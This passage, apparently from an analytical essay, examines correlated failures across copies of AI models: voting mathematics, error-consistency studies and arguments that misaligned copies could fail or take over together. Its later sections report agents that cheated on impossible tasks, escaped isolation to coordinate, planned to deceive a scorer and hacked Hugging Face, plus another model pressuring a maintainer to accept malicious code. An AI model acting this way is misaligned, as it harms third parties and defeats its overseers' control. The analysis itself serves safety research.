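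Liu gives exact bounds for what voting can achieve at a given p and ρ. For these values, the error with unlimited voters can be anything from 0 to about 4.3 per cent, so the table includes both extremes. Eckhardt and Lee had already doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how failure probabilities vary with the input. The effective number of voters can be misleading for the same reason. At a correlation of 0.19 it never exceeds 5.2, and five independent voters would err on 0.12 per cent of inputs. But if every voter always fails on the same 1 per cent of inputs, the error never falls below 1 per cent.

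In the last row, adding voters beyond 13 makes the result worse. On inputs that the model gets wrong in slightly more than half of runs, a small group of voters is right nearly half the time by luck, but a very large group is almost always wrong. Eckhardt and Lee found a similar effect in one of their examples, where seven programs did better than any larger number.

A large majority doesn't prove that an answer is right. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026), Krishnamaneni and Kurni model a vote among nine AI agents that rely on the same flawed evidence in 10 per cent of cases. Each agent errs 20 per cent of the time in ordinary cases and 80 per cent when the evidence is flawed, or 26 per cent overall. The majority errs in 11.57 per cent of cases, about twice the 5.7 per cent for nine independent agents with the same overall error rate.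 If flawed evidence instead misleads each agent 90 per cent of the time, 24 per cent of unanimous verdicts are wrong.

Liu gives a simple rule for judging whether voting is worthwhile. Using three voters instead of one can change accuracy by at most half the rate at which two runs differ, with one right and the other wrong. The third vote decides the result only when the first two differ, and a single run would already have been right in half of those cases.

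Liu tested small models on yes-or-no questions, such as whether two questions mean the same. When Qwen2.5-7B ran at a low temperature (with little randomness in its choice of words), its runs differed on about 0.6 per cent of questions. Allowing for sampling error, three votes could raise its accuracy by at most 0.46 percentage points. On longer questions, three votes raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B at a very high temperature by 3.22 points. Raising Llama's temperature also made its single runs less accurate, so some of that gain probably came from undoing mistakes that the high temperature had caused.

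### A claim of 3.4 errors per million

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) claims that voting can bring language models up to an industrial standard of reliability. That standard comes from Six Sigma, a quality programme that Motorola pioneered in the 1980s, with a target of at most 3.4 defects per million opportunities. Patel, Surendira and colleagues work for Lyzr, which sells software for AI agents.

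The paper's system breaks a task into small actions and assigns each action to several runs, which can use different models. It groups similar answers and picks one from the largest group. According to the paper, a single run of GPT-4o-mini fails on 5 per cent of actions, while the full system, with up to 13 runs per action, fails on 3.4 per million, which would be a 14,700-fold improvement.

The calculation assumes that errors in separate runs are independent. Patel and colleagues justify this by noting that the runs use different random seeds and temperatures. A new seed changes which words are sampled from the model, but it does not change θ(x).

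The paper also has a formula for correlated errors:

P(wrong) = (1 − ρ) × P_ind + ρ × p

Here P_ind is the voting error for independent voters. The formula assumes that all the voters are right or wrong together in a share ρ of cases and err independently in the rest. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.4 between runs of the same model and 0.08 between models from different families. With p = 5 per cent, 13 voters and ρ = 0.08, their formula gives about 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the claimed rate. With ρ = 0.4 it gives 20,000. In both cases, nearly all the errors come from the term ρ × p, which doesn't depend on the number of voters.

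An error rate of 4,000 per million would still be about a twelfth of a single run's. But the formula is not exact, since ρ doesn't determine the voting error. Applying Liu's method to 13 voters with p = 5 per cent and ρ = 0.08 gives a minimum of about 170 wrong majorities per million, which is fifty times the claimed rate. This minimum assumes all voters have the same θ(x), which is only roughly true of different models.

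The paper nevertheless concludes that the system can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. This is an algebra mistake, because the paper's formula for the highest tolerable ρ actually gives 1 − ρ. The correct limit for 13 voters is about 0.00005, so the reported correlation of 0.08 is some 1,700 times too high. The 11 voters in the paper's own example would miss the target even with no correlation, because 11 independent voters produce 5.8 wrong majorities per million.

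The evaluation doesn't establish whether the system works better in practice than the formula suggests. Patel and colleagues describe three uses, in processing financial documents, routing customer requests and analysing contracts, but they don't give the number of workflows or actions they ran. At 3.4 errors per million, they would have had to check about 294,000 actions to expect a single error. They write in an appendix that the defect rates "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", which suggests that the rates were calculated rather than counted from observed errors. But the formula gives 1.0 error per million for 13 voters, not 3.4, which is the Six Sigma target.

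The system also rarely uses 13 voters. It starts with five and adds more only if they disagree too much, which reportedly happened in about 11 per cent of actions. If all five give the same wrong answer, the system accepts it without running the other eight. In the example where 1 per cent of inputs always fail, this would happen at least 10,000 times per million inputs.

Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct systematic errors that all the agents share. They say that voting failed in their tests only when a task was ambiguous or needed specialised knowledge that no agent had. The headline figure excludes these inputs, even though θ(x) is likely to exceed one half on them and they set the limit on what voting can achieve.

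The difference matters most for long tasks, which the system was meant to make safe. At 3.4 errors per million, a workflow of 294 actions would finish correctly 99.9 per cent of the time. The paper mistakenly gives the length of that workflow as 294,000 actions. At 4,000 errors per million, a workflow of 100 actions would finish correctly about 67 per cent of the time, assuming that its actions fail independently.

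### Ten thousand copies at work

Most deployed copies work on separate tasks rather than voting on the same question, so adding copies means more work done and more chances for failure. Correlation between their failures changes how many happen at once, but not the average number.

Suppose there are two fleets of 10,000 copies, and each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day. The expected number of failures in each fleet is one a day. Copies in the first fleet fail independently, while those in the second fail only when a single trigger makes them all fail together.

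| On a given day | Independent failures | One shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures | 37% | 99.99% |
| Chance of ten or more failures | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that all 10,000 fail | practically zero | 1 in 10,000 |

The independent fleet would have a day with ten or more failures about once in 25,000 years. The other fleet would lose every copy about once in 27 years. It would still look safer most of the time, because it has a 96 per cent chance of getting through a year without a failure. The independent fleet would have about 365 failures a year, which its operators could learn from.

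The two fleets are equally harmful on average if 10,000 failures on one day do as much harm as 10,000 spread over 27 years. Often the failures on one day do more harm, because people can deal with one failure a day but not with thousands at once, as Waymo's remote staff found during the San Francisco power cut.

For all copies to fail together, a trigger must also reach every copy on the same day, and many triggers don't. The towed pickup in Phoenix, for example, could only affect the Waymo cars that came up behind it. A software update, a particular date or a news event that everyone asks about could reach far more copies. A fleet's reliability therefore depends on the correlation between copies' failures on the same day, which may be much lower than the correlation between runs on the same input.

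But in a large fleet even a very low correlation matters. With N copies, the variance in the number of failures is

N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

With 10,000 copies, a correlation of only 0.0001 between any two copies' failures doubles the variance in the number of failures, but it is too small to notice in a test of two copies. If 1 per cent of each copy's risk comes from a trigger that all the copies share and the rest is independent, a day with ten or more failures is about ten times as likely as it would be if all the risk were independent. On nine out of ten such days, all 10,000 copies fail.

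## How much of a model's error is the same in every run?

Asking a model again helps only if the second run can succeed where the first failed. The chance that it fails as well follows from the error rate p and the correlation ρ between runs:

P(second run fails, given that the first failed) = p + ρ × (1 − p)

If one run of Qwen2.5-7B gets a problem wrong, a second run would also get it wrong 56 to 68 per cent of the time, given the model's error rate and the range of correlations that Yu and colleagues measured on school mathematics.

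Three other studies looked at different tasks, and their results seem hard to reconcile. One found that repeated errors make up a larger share of all errors in larger models. Another found that errors vary more the longer a model works on a problem, and the third found almost no repeated errors in a task of a million steps.

### Wrong answers that never vary

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (weights), on short factual questions from SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (trivia). They first took each model's answer at temperature zero. If it was wrong, they drew 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same, and inconsistent otherwise.

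A model that gives a particular wrong answer in 90 per cent of runs would produce fifteen matches in a row only about 21 per cent of the time, and one that gives it in 99 per cent of runs would do so 86 per cent of the time. The label therefore mostly applies to questions on which the failure probability θ(x) is close to 1. Some inconsistent errors are on questions that another run would get right, but on other questions every run may give a different wrong answer. Voting across runs can't correct those errors, though the disagreement would at least warn the user.

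Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors. On questions like these, a larger model is right more often, but when it is wrong, asking it again is less likely to help.

Tan and colleagues did not establish what causes self-consistent errors. They suggest common misconceptions in the training data, or biases from later stages of training. Mistakes in the answer key could have the same effect, because the test would mark a correct answer wrong in every run. But a faulty key would mark all good models wrong on the same questions, and self-consistent errors rarely overlap between models, so faulty keys are probably not the main cause.

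### When agreement hides the error

Many error-detection methods rely on disagreement between samples. Semantic entropy, for example, draws several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they are spread. Tan and colleagues compared it with three other methods on four models and both sets of questions. They scored each method by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 1 is perfect, and guessing gives 0.5.

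| Method | What it measures | Score on inconsistent errors | Score on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Spread of meanings among ten answers | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Answer probability | Average log-probability of the words in the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Self-assessment | Probability of "true" when the model judges its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
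| Probe | Output of a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy did poorly partly because Tan and colleagues selected errors on which all the samples agreed, which left almost no disagreement to detect. The score can fall below 0.5 because a model's correct answers sometimes vary and then look more suspicious than its errors.

The other results are more informative, since the definition doesn't force those methods to fail. The probe did best, so a model's activations contain some information that separates self-consistent errors from correct answers. But it was trained and tested on the same kind of question. When Tan and colleagues trained it on one set of questions and tested it on the other, its score on self-consistent errors was only 0.69 to 0.79.

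Adding a second probe, which used a different model's activations as that model processed the answer, raised the scores from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. Even a small second model helped. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the science questions, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the score from 0.825 to 0.845, and a 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.879.

A system that calls in a person only when its copies disagree would pass on self-consistent errors without alerting anyone.

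### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wanted to know how very capable AI systems will fail. A system might steadily pursue a goal that nobody intended, or it might act unpredictably and cause something more like an industrial accident. To measure the difference, they ran models many times on the same task and split the error into two parts. Bias is the gap between the model's average output and the right one, and variance is the scatter of individual runs around that average:

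Error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence = total variance / total error

Error-incoherence is 0 if every run makes the same error, and approaches 1 if almost all the error comes from variation between runs.

When each run either passes or fails, the measure is the chance that a second run succeeds, given that the first failed. The error on input x is then θ(x), the squared bias is θ(x)², and the variance is θ(x) × (1 − θ(x)). Dividing the average variance by the average error gives this chance, which would be 0.32 to 0.44 for Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics. Hägele and colleagues used this pass-or-fail form for programming tasks. Their main measure for multiple-choice questions compares probability distributions, so the interpretation is only approximate there.

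The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (real programming problems with automatically tested solutions), and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Each question had at least 30 samples. On GPQA and MMLU, these came from running ten prompts, each with different example questions, three times. Some of the variance in those samples comes from the changed prompts, so copies that receive identical prompts would probably vary less.

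In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding. Models reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question, split at the median length. Error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same in both halves.

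Programming tasks that took more actions also had more failed tests. A higher failure rate by itself makes a second run more likely to fail too, which should lower error-incoherence. Error-incoherence rose instead, so the correlation between runs must have been lower on the longer tasks. This may be because small differences between runs build up unless something corrects them.

When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini on GPQA, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers while the bias stayed the same, as theory predicts. They point out that averaging is often impractical for an agent that acts in the world. If one run has deleted a database, for example, a second run can't start from the same place.

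Results on model size were mixed. On easy MMLU questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence, so more of their remaining error was the same in every run. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As these models got larger, bias fell faster than variance.

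### Objections to the "hot mess" conclusion

One criticism of the ratio is that it doesn't show how many errors a model makes. RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error is variance, so it counts as highly incoherent, yet it almost always does what it is aiming for. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. A model with few errors may therefore be very good at pursuing a goal, even if most of its error is variance.

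RobertM also disputes the emphasis on larger models being more incoherent. He argues that in most of the experiments, error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models got larger. For Google's Gemma 3 models, it fell in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly only in the hardest group. A member of the paper's team replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name for what they measured, and agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence", which the later text changes to "error-incoherence".

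Another objection is that the paper ignores AI systems that hide their aims until they can act on them. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, answers that such a system would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that its developers didn't want. That is true only if the test gives the system an occasion to act, because a system that behaves well on every test question adds nothing to either bias or variance.

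*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison between short and long runs on the same question. A short argument may be able to support only one or two of the answer choices, while a longer one can make more of them look plausible. The extra variation would then reflect the questions rather than the models. This objection weakens the case for predicting how future models will fail, but it matters less for redundancy, because θ(x) already depends on both the model and the question, and a second run helps equally whichever of them causes the variation. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* objects that a single figure combines several kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

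Hägele and colleagues stress that bias can only be measured against a well-defined target, such as an answer key or a set of software tests. They had no such target for open-ended versions of the safety questions, so they measured only how much the answers varied in meaning. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, argues that this makes the method unsafe as a basis for policy. After an update, a model's answers could move steadily away from reality while remaining consistent with each other and passing the usual tests. Kinne has a commercial interest in the problem, since she founded a company that offers a way to detect such drift. But she describes a real gap, because much of the work people give to AI agents has no answer key, which makes an error shared by every copy hard to recognise.

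### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for redundancy. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes at least 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move counts as failure.

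MAKER gave each move to a new run of gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, which received only the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position. The run had to return the next move and the resulting position. For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If only one wrong answer competes with the right one, and a run gives it with probability θ, the wrong answer wins the vote with probability

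P(wrong answer wins) = θ³ / (θ³ + (1 − θ)³)

The model's error rate was about 1 in 1,000, so running it once per move would have produced about a thousand mistakes. With voting, the formula gives one mistake in a billion moves, or about a 0.1 per cent chance of any mistake in the whole task, and MAKER made none.

The formula assumes that θ is the same for every move. To check that errors didn't repeat, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 random moves, and no move went wrong in both runs. This is limited evidence, because an error rate of 1 in 1,000 implies only about ten errors per run. Even if each error had a one in five chance of repeating, there would be about an 11 per cent chance that none did.

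The full task was a much larger test, and it did reveal repeated errors. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. The actual number was much higher when the system accepted long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones. Meyerson and colleagues reduced it by discarding any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (words or parts of words). Answers above about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 per cent of the time, but they were so rare that a test of average accuracy would have given little warning.

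One move, number 10,241, needed 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues reproduce, the model mistook the disk at the bottom of one peg for the one on top, so it chose an illegal move. Some runs then wrote the moved disk at one end of the list and some at the other, so the system counted their answers as different candidates. If they had all written it in the same place, the system would have counted their votes together and the result would have been closer.

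If θ had been 0.6 on a move, that move would have gone wrong 77 per cent of the time despite the voting. The perfect result is therefore good evidence that very few of the million moves, if any, had a wrong answer that was more likely than the right one. But the moves were very similar. The strategy in the prompt alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Each run only had to apply one of these rules correctly, not work out how to solve the puzzle. If the strategy had been wrong, every later run would have inherited the mistake.

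Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested execution, not insight. In a preliminary experiment, they had a similar system work out its own way to break up multiplication problems. With enough votes, it solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95 per cent of those with two six-digit numbers. For tasks with more persistent errors, they suggest rewording the prompt between runs. This may not help much, because Yu and colleagues gained little from varying the prompts.

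### Why the results differ

Temperature doesn't explain why MAKER had fewer repeated errors than the factual questions did. MAKER used a temperature of 0 for the first vote on each move and 0.1 for the rest, while Tan and colleagues used 0.5 for the factual questions. A lower temperature makes runs more alike, so it should have given MAKER more repeated errors.

Differences between the tasks are a better explanation. Answering a short factual question depends mostly on what the model learned in training. If it learned that the wrong person wrote a book, sampling another answer rarely changes the name. In the Hanoi puzzle, the prompt contains all the information needed, and most errors are slips in applying a rule that the model nearly always applies correctly. A run of a long reasoning or programming task can fail because of a gap in what the model learned or because one of many steps went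 wrong, and more steps create more ways for two runs to differ.

The findings on model size also conflict less than they seem to. Tan and colleagues found that the share of repeated errors grows with model size on short questions, and Hägele and colleagues found the same tendency on easy ones. The results differ only on hard questions that need long reasoning, where the evidence is noisy.

The share of a model's error that repeats in every run therefore depends on the mix of tasks it is given, so a developer can't measure it once and apply the result to every use. A company whose customers mostly ask for facts may gain much less from repeated runs than one whose customers ask for computer programs. The share may also change with new models. All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and the o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 results date from summer 2025.

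### What an average share leaves out

Error-incoherence is a poor guide to rare failures, even when measured on the right tasks. Suppose a model fails in 5 per cent of runs on almost every input, but in every run on one input in 100,000. Its error-incoherence would be 0.9498, compared with 0.95 without the rare input, a difference too small for any practical test to detect.

Taking more samples per question wouldn't solve the problem if the test doesn't include the rare input. Hägele and colleagues used 5,700 MMLU questions, and a random test of that size would have about a 6 per cent chance of including such an input. They also checked their estimates with 100 samples per question and found that about 30 were enough for a stable average over the whole test, but not necessarily for each question.

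The measure also gives every error the same weight, whether the model misspells a name or deletes a customer's records. A rare, severe failure hardly affects the score, but redundancy makes it a larger share of the remaining risk. In the example, 13 voters would reduce the ordinary errors to about one per million inputs. The input that always fails would still cause ten errors per million, or about nine in ten of those remaining.

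## Does a misaligned disposition appear in every copy?

A model is misaligned if it pursues something its developers did not intend, such as getting a passing score by any available means instead of solving the problem honestly. Every copy shares this disposition because it is in the weights. How many copies act on it at once depends on what they encounter and whether they can influence each other.

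### Why researchers expected AIs to fail together

Researchers worried about this long before anyone could observe it. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) argues that training selects whatever behaviour scores well, and that a system seeking influence for its own sake would score well because doing what its trainers reward is a good way to gain influence. Such systems would mostly behave well as long as people could still correct them. They would stop once society depended on automation too heavily to recover from many systems failing together, which Christiano calls a "correlated automation failure".

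He expects this to happen when society is already vulnerable, for example during a war or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems fail in response to a local shock. Their failures put other systems in situations further from anything in their training, and those systems fail as well.

The systems in this scenario can fail together without being identical, because they have the same reason to wait for the same opportunity and because each failure makes the next more likely. Christiano adds that if people deal well with small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would prompt a serious response.

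Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that advanced AIs would probably also be very similar to one another. Training such a model costs far more than running it, so its developer can deploy many copies. He expected most other organisations to pay to use the model rather than train their own, and rivals that trained their own to imitate a method that had already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. He also expected developers to use the first advanced model to help build its successors, which may have similar aims.

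Hubinger therefore expects all advanced AIs to be aligned, or misaligned, to about the same degree. If so, people couldn't rely on well-behaved AIs to keep badly behaved ones in check, because the two would not exist at the same time. He also doubts there will be a warning shot for deception, meaning a case where a deployed model causes obvious real-world harm while trying to avoid detection. Deceptive models with the same aims could all wait until nobody could stop them, and then act together.

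### Objections to Hubinger's argument

Critics replied that AIs built with the same algorithms may still have different aims. Developers fine-tune a general model for particular tasks by training it further on different data, which could change how well it is aligned. Hubinger answered that fine-tuning a sufficiently general model mostly specifies which task it should do and leaves its underlying aims unchanged. The dispute matters for his forecast about the whole AI industry but doesn't arise for exact copies, which have the same weights by definition.

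One supporter of his view pointed out that the fighter planes of rival countries in the Second World War were much alike. Another commenter replied that the Manhattan Project developed two designs of atomic bomb because nobody knew which would work better, and both worked.

Other critics questioned whether similar AIs would cooperate easily. Humans are built very similarly and still fight, and even identical systems can come into conflict if each wants something for itself. Some later evidence supports these critics. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude agents in a shared codebase slightly different goals, such as converting the code to different programming languages. The agents often tried to shut each other down, and some sabotaged others with self-replicating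 malware.

The longest argument was about warning shots. A critic expected early deceptive models to be clumsy enough to get caught, unless AIs' abilities made a sudden leap. A defender of Hubinger's view compared the models to a ship's crew planning a mutiny. The crew's discontent can grow gradually without the captain noticing, because they keep quiet until they are strong enough to win. Similarly, if models learn to judge whether a takeover would succeed before they can carry one out, their first attempt could succeed.

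### Lasting goals and triggered dispositions

Hubinger and Christiano both had in mind AIs that keep the same goal in every situation and hide it when necessary. Anderson argues that a goal that appears only in certain contexts can also be dangerous. For example, a model might cheat only when it concludes that its task is impossible. The rest of the time it has no aim to hide, so an examiner who questions it or monitors its ordinary work will find nothing wrong. Some developers' safety arguments rely on evidence that a model has no lasting hidden goal, but that evidence would not rule out a goal that appears only in certain contexts.

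Suppose that on one day in 1,000 a copy meets the trigger for such a disposition, and that it then misbehaves with a probability of 90 per cent. Its chance of misbehaving on a randomly chosen day is

0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009

or 0.09 per cent. If the copies meet the trigger on separate days, then one copy's misbehaviour today is no reason to expect it from another, whose chance is still 0.09 per cent. But if they all meet it on the same day, the other copy's chance rises to 90 per cent, a thousand times as high. As with the two fleets of 10,000 copies, the average number of cases is the same either way, but a shared trigger makes them all happen at once.

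Copies can fail together without planning it or signalling each other, as long as they encounter the same trigger at about the same time. If the trigger is a date, every copy that can see a calendar encounters it on the same day. Anderson gives the example of a codebase that all of an AI company's internal agents work in. A trigger there would miss the copies that customers use, but it could reach those doing the company's most sensitive work. A trigger on a popular web page would reach copies as they open the page, perhaps over several days, so someone might notice the first failures in time to take the page down.

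Such a trigger could be a backdoor, which is a phrase or other signal that somebody has secretly trained the model to respond to. It could also be an association that human readers would not notice, or an idea that agents find persuasive. Anderson notes that the cause affects how widely the failures are correlated. A backdoor would probably affect only the models that contain it, while a persuasive idea might affect models from several companies.

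### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

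Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI gave them the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, although OpenAI had turned off the model's filters against cyber misuse for the test.

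The trouble began with a flaw in the benchmark, whose developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and, while looking, noticed traces of other agents in an internal service they all used to install software. On the evening of 8 July, one agent used this service to post a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

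Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and concluded from it that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI was not using such a check, so they could have got full marks by submitting the answers. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to find information about how the scorer worked.

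On the morning of 11 July, an agent showed the others that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. The share of agents on the message board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. The agents reached private database records and code repositories. Early on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same time, probably because some outside process had ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

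### What share of the copies joined?

The answer depends heavily on which agents are counted.

| Agents counted | Number | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All agents that OpenAI launched | Tens of thousands | Under 4% |
| Agents that used the message board by 13 July | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Agents active on the board as the attack grew | 533 | Over 90% |

The figure in the top row assumes that OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents and that only agents on the message board took part.

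None of these percentages is the probability that a copy would attack Hugging Face on its own. Most of the agents in the top row never found the message board, and many had tasks they could solve honestly, so they never faced the same choice. The agents in the bottom row could see others attacking and use what they had already achieved. Anderson points out that these agents were unlikely to have found the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat, which may have made them easier to persuade.

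One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but gave two reasons to go on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The first reason came from its surroundings and the second from the other agents.

Wijk and colleagues also had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 25 as having an assignment from another agent or dividing up the work, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not check the classifications in detail. Even the agents that cared only about the scorer had learned of the attack from the message board, so these numbers do not measure how many would have attacked alone.

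The count of 700 also comes from an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched the transcripts for agents taking part in the attack. The investigators estimate that their transcripts cover the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board, so they probably did not miss many participants. But GPT-5.6 Sol often made errors. Copies of it had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators did not catch it lying to them but could not rule out that it had.

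### The agents that did not join

About 500 agents used the message board but did not take part in the attack. Some could not have joined because they had finished their runs on 9 July. Of the 533 agents that were active as the attack grew, at least 480 joined it quickly.

Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that realised another was probably uploading malicious datasets and decided to take no part in it. A second agent had ethical concerns about restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines and apparently did neither, but it continued to use stolen credentials. A third asked the other agents whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset. One of them objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system, and the email was never sent.

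Copies with the same weights can make different decisions, just as a model can answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. If ten copies each have a 90 per cent chance of joining an attack and decide separately, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will refuse. But a refusal protects others only if the copy also stops the attack or reports it. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human about the hacking or cheating, but none did. Some reasoned that it was not their task or that they had no way to reach anyone, though they did not look for a way.

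### Ten runs out of 122

On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, announced that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a real attack during its cybersecurity tests. The model had pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. AISI counted unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent.

If the runs were independent, this result would suggest an underlying rate between roughly 4 and 15 per cent on those tests. But according to Anderson, copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other runs, and used accounts that other agents had created, so an unsanctioned action in one run could have made another possible. If the correlation between any two runs were only 0.1, the 122 runs would provide about as much information as nine independent ones, and the true rate could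 lie well outside the 4 to 15 per cent range.

The rate also depends on the tasks. Runs that share a task may contain the same trigger, so a different set of tests could produce many more unsanctioned actions or none. Every copy of Mythos 5 has the disposition that led to those ten runs, so the 8 per cent rate does not mean that only 8 per cent of copies are misaligned.

### Weights, surroundings and influence

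Copies of a model can misbehave together for three reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Source of dependence | Example from the Hugging Face attack | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | A tendency to cheat when a task seems impossible | Retraining the model |
| Shared surroundings | Impossible tasks and the same paper about the benchmark | Repairing the tasks or varying them |
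| Influence between copies | Requests, assignments and stolen credentials on the message board | Isolating the agents properly |

Some agents did the same things without having learned them from each other. OpenAI replaced the software service on 6 July, which erased the messages earlier agents had left there. By 8 July, agents in the new runs were exchanging messages again. The agent that founded the main message board that evening did not know that others had set up a different one about five hours earlier. Two agents also thought of a personal mailbox within a few hours of each other, apparently independently.

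These parallel inventions suggest a shared disposition, but the agents also had the same surroundings, so the inventions don't show how much the weights contributed. The copies of GPT-5.6 Sol allow a rough comparison because their weights differed from those of the other agents on the board. They accounted for about 10 per cent of the transcripts from agents on the board but about 5 per cent of the attackers. If these rounded figures are accurate, about 30 per cent of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined the attack, compared with about 60 per cent of the internal model's agents. The weights may explain the difference, but it could also have arisen because the two groups ran at different times or had different budgets.

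Training may have made the agents more open to influence. Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks training agents to work under an orchestrator (an agent that assigns tasks to others) played an important part in making them defer to each other. He does not yet know whether other companies' training has the same effect. OpenAI's researchers said in a talk at the Black Hat security conference that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. If those runs earned high scores, training may have reinforced the habit in the weights that all later copies received.

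Influence can make a rare disposition look common. Suppose that a share s of agents would misbehave without any encouragement, and that each agent that misbehaves leads R others to do the same, on average. Those others lead R² more, and so on. As long as R is below 1 and only a small part of the group is affected, the total share is

s × (1 + R + R² + ...) = s / (1 − R)

If s is 1 in 1,000 and R is 0.9, about 1 in 100 agents will misbehave, ten times as many as in a test of isolated copies. If R is above 1, a single agent can set off a chain that reaches much of the group. The rapid growth of the Hugging Face attack is consistent with a high R, but the agents also had a common reason to join as soon as they learned the attack worked.

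Anderson likewise considers it unclear how strongly misbehaviour spreads between agents. He cites a 2026 experimental study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the risks from such spread are currently easy to mitigate. But he suspects that experimenters may find it hard to reproduce the kinds of ideas that would emerge and spread in a real group of agents.

Researchers could separate the three sources by running copies of one model under three conditions: isolated copies with a wide variety of tasks, isolated copies with the same impossible task, and copies with that task that can exchange messages. The increase in misaligned behavior from the first condition to the second would measure the effect of the surroundings, and the increase from the second to the third would measure the copies' influence on each other. Repeating all three with another model would show how much depends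 on the weights.

Agents that influence each other don't always cooperate. Some agents on the message board ignored requests to wait or overwrote each other's work. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, at least 19 agents adopted cryptographic signatures to prove who had written a message. Most of them probably had the same weights, but as critics of Hubinger's argument would have expected, this did not give them a reliable way to recognise or trust each other.

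### How far the incident bears out the warnings

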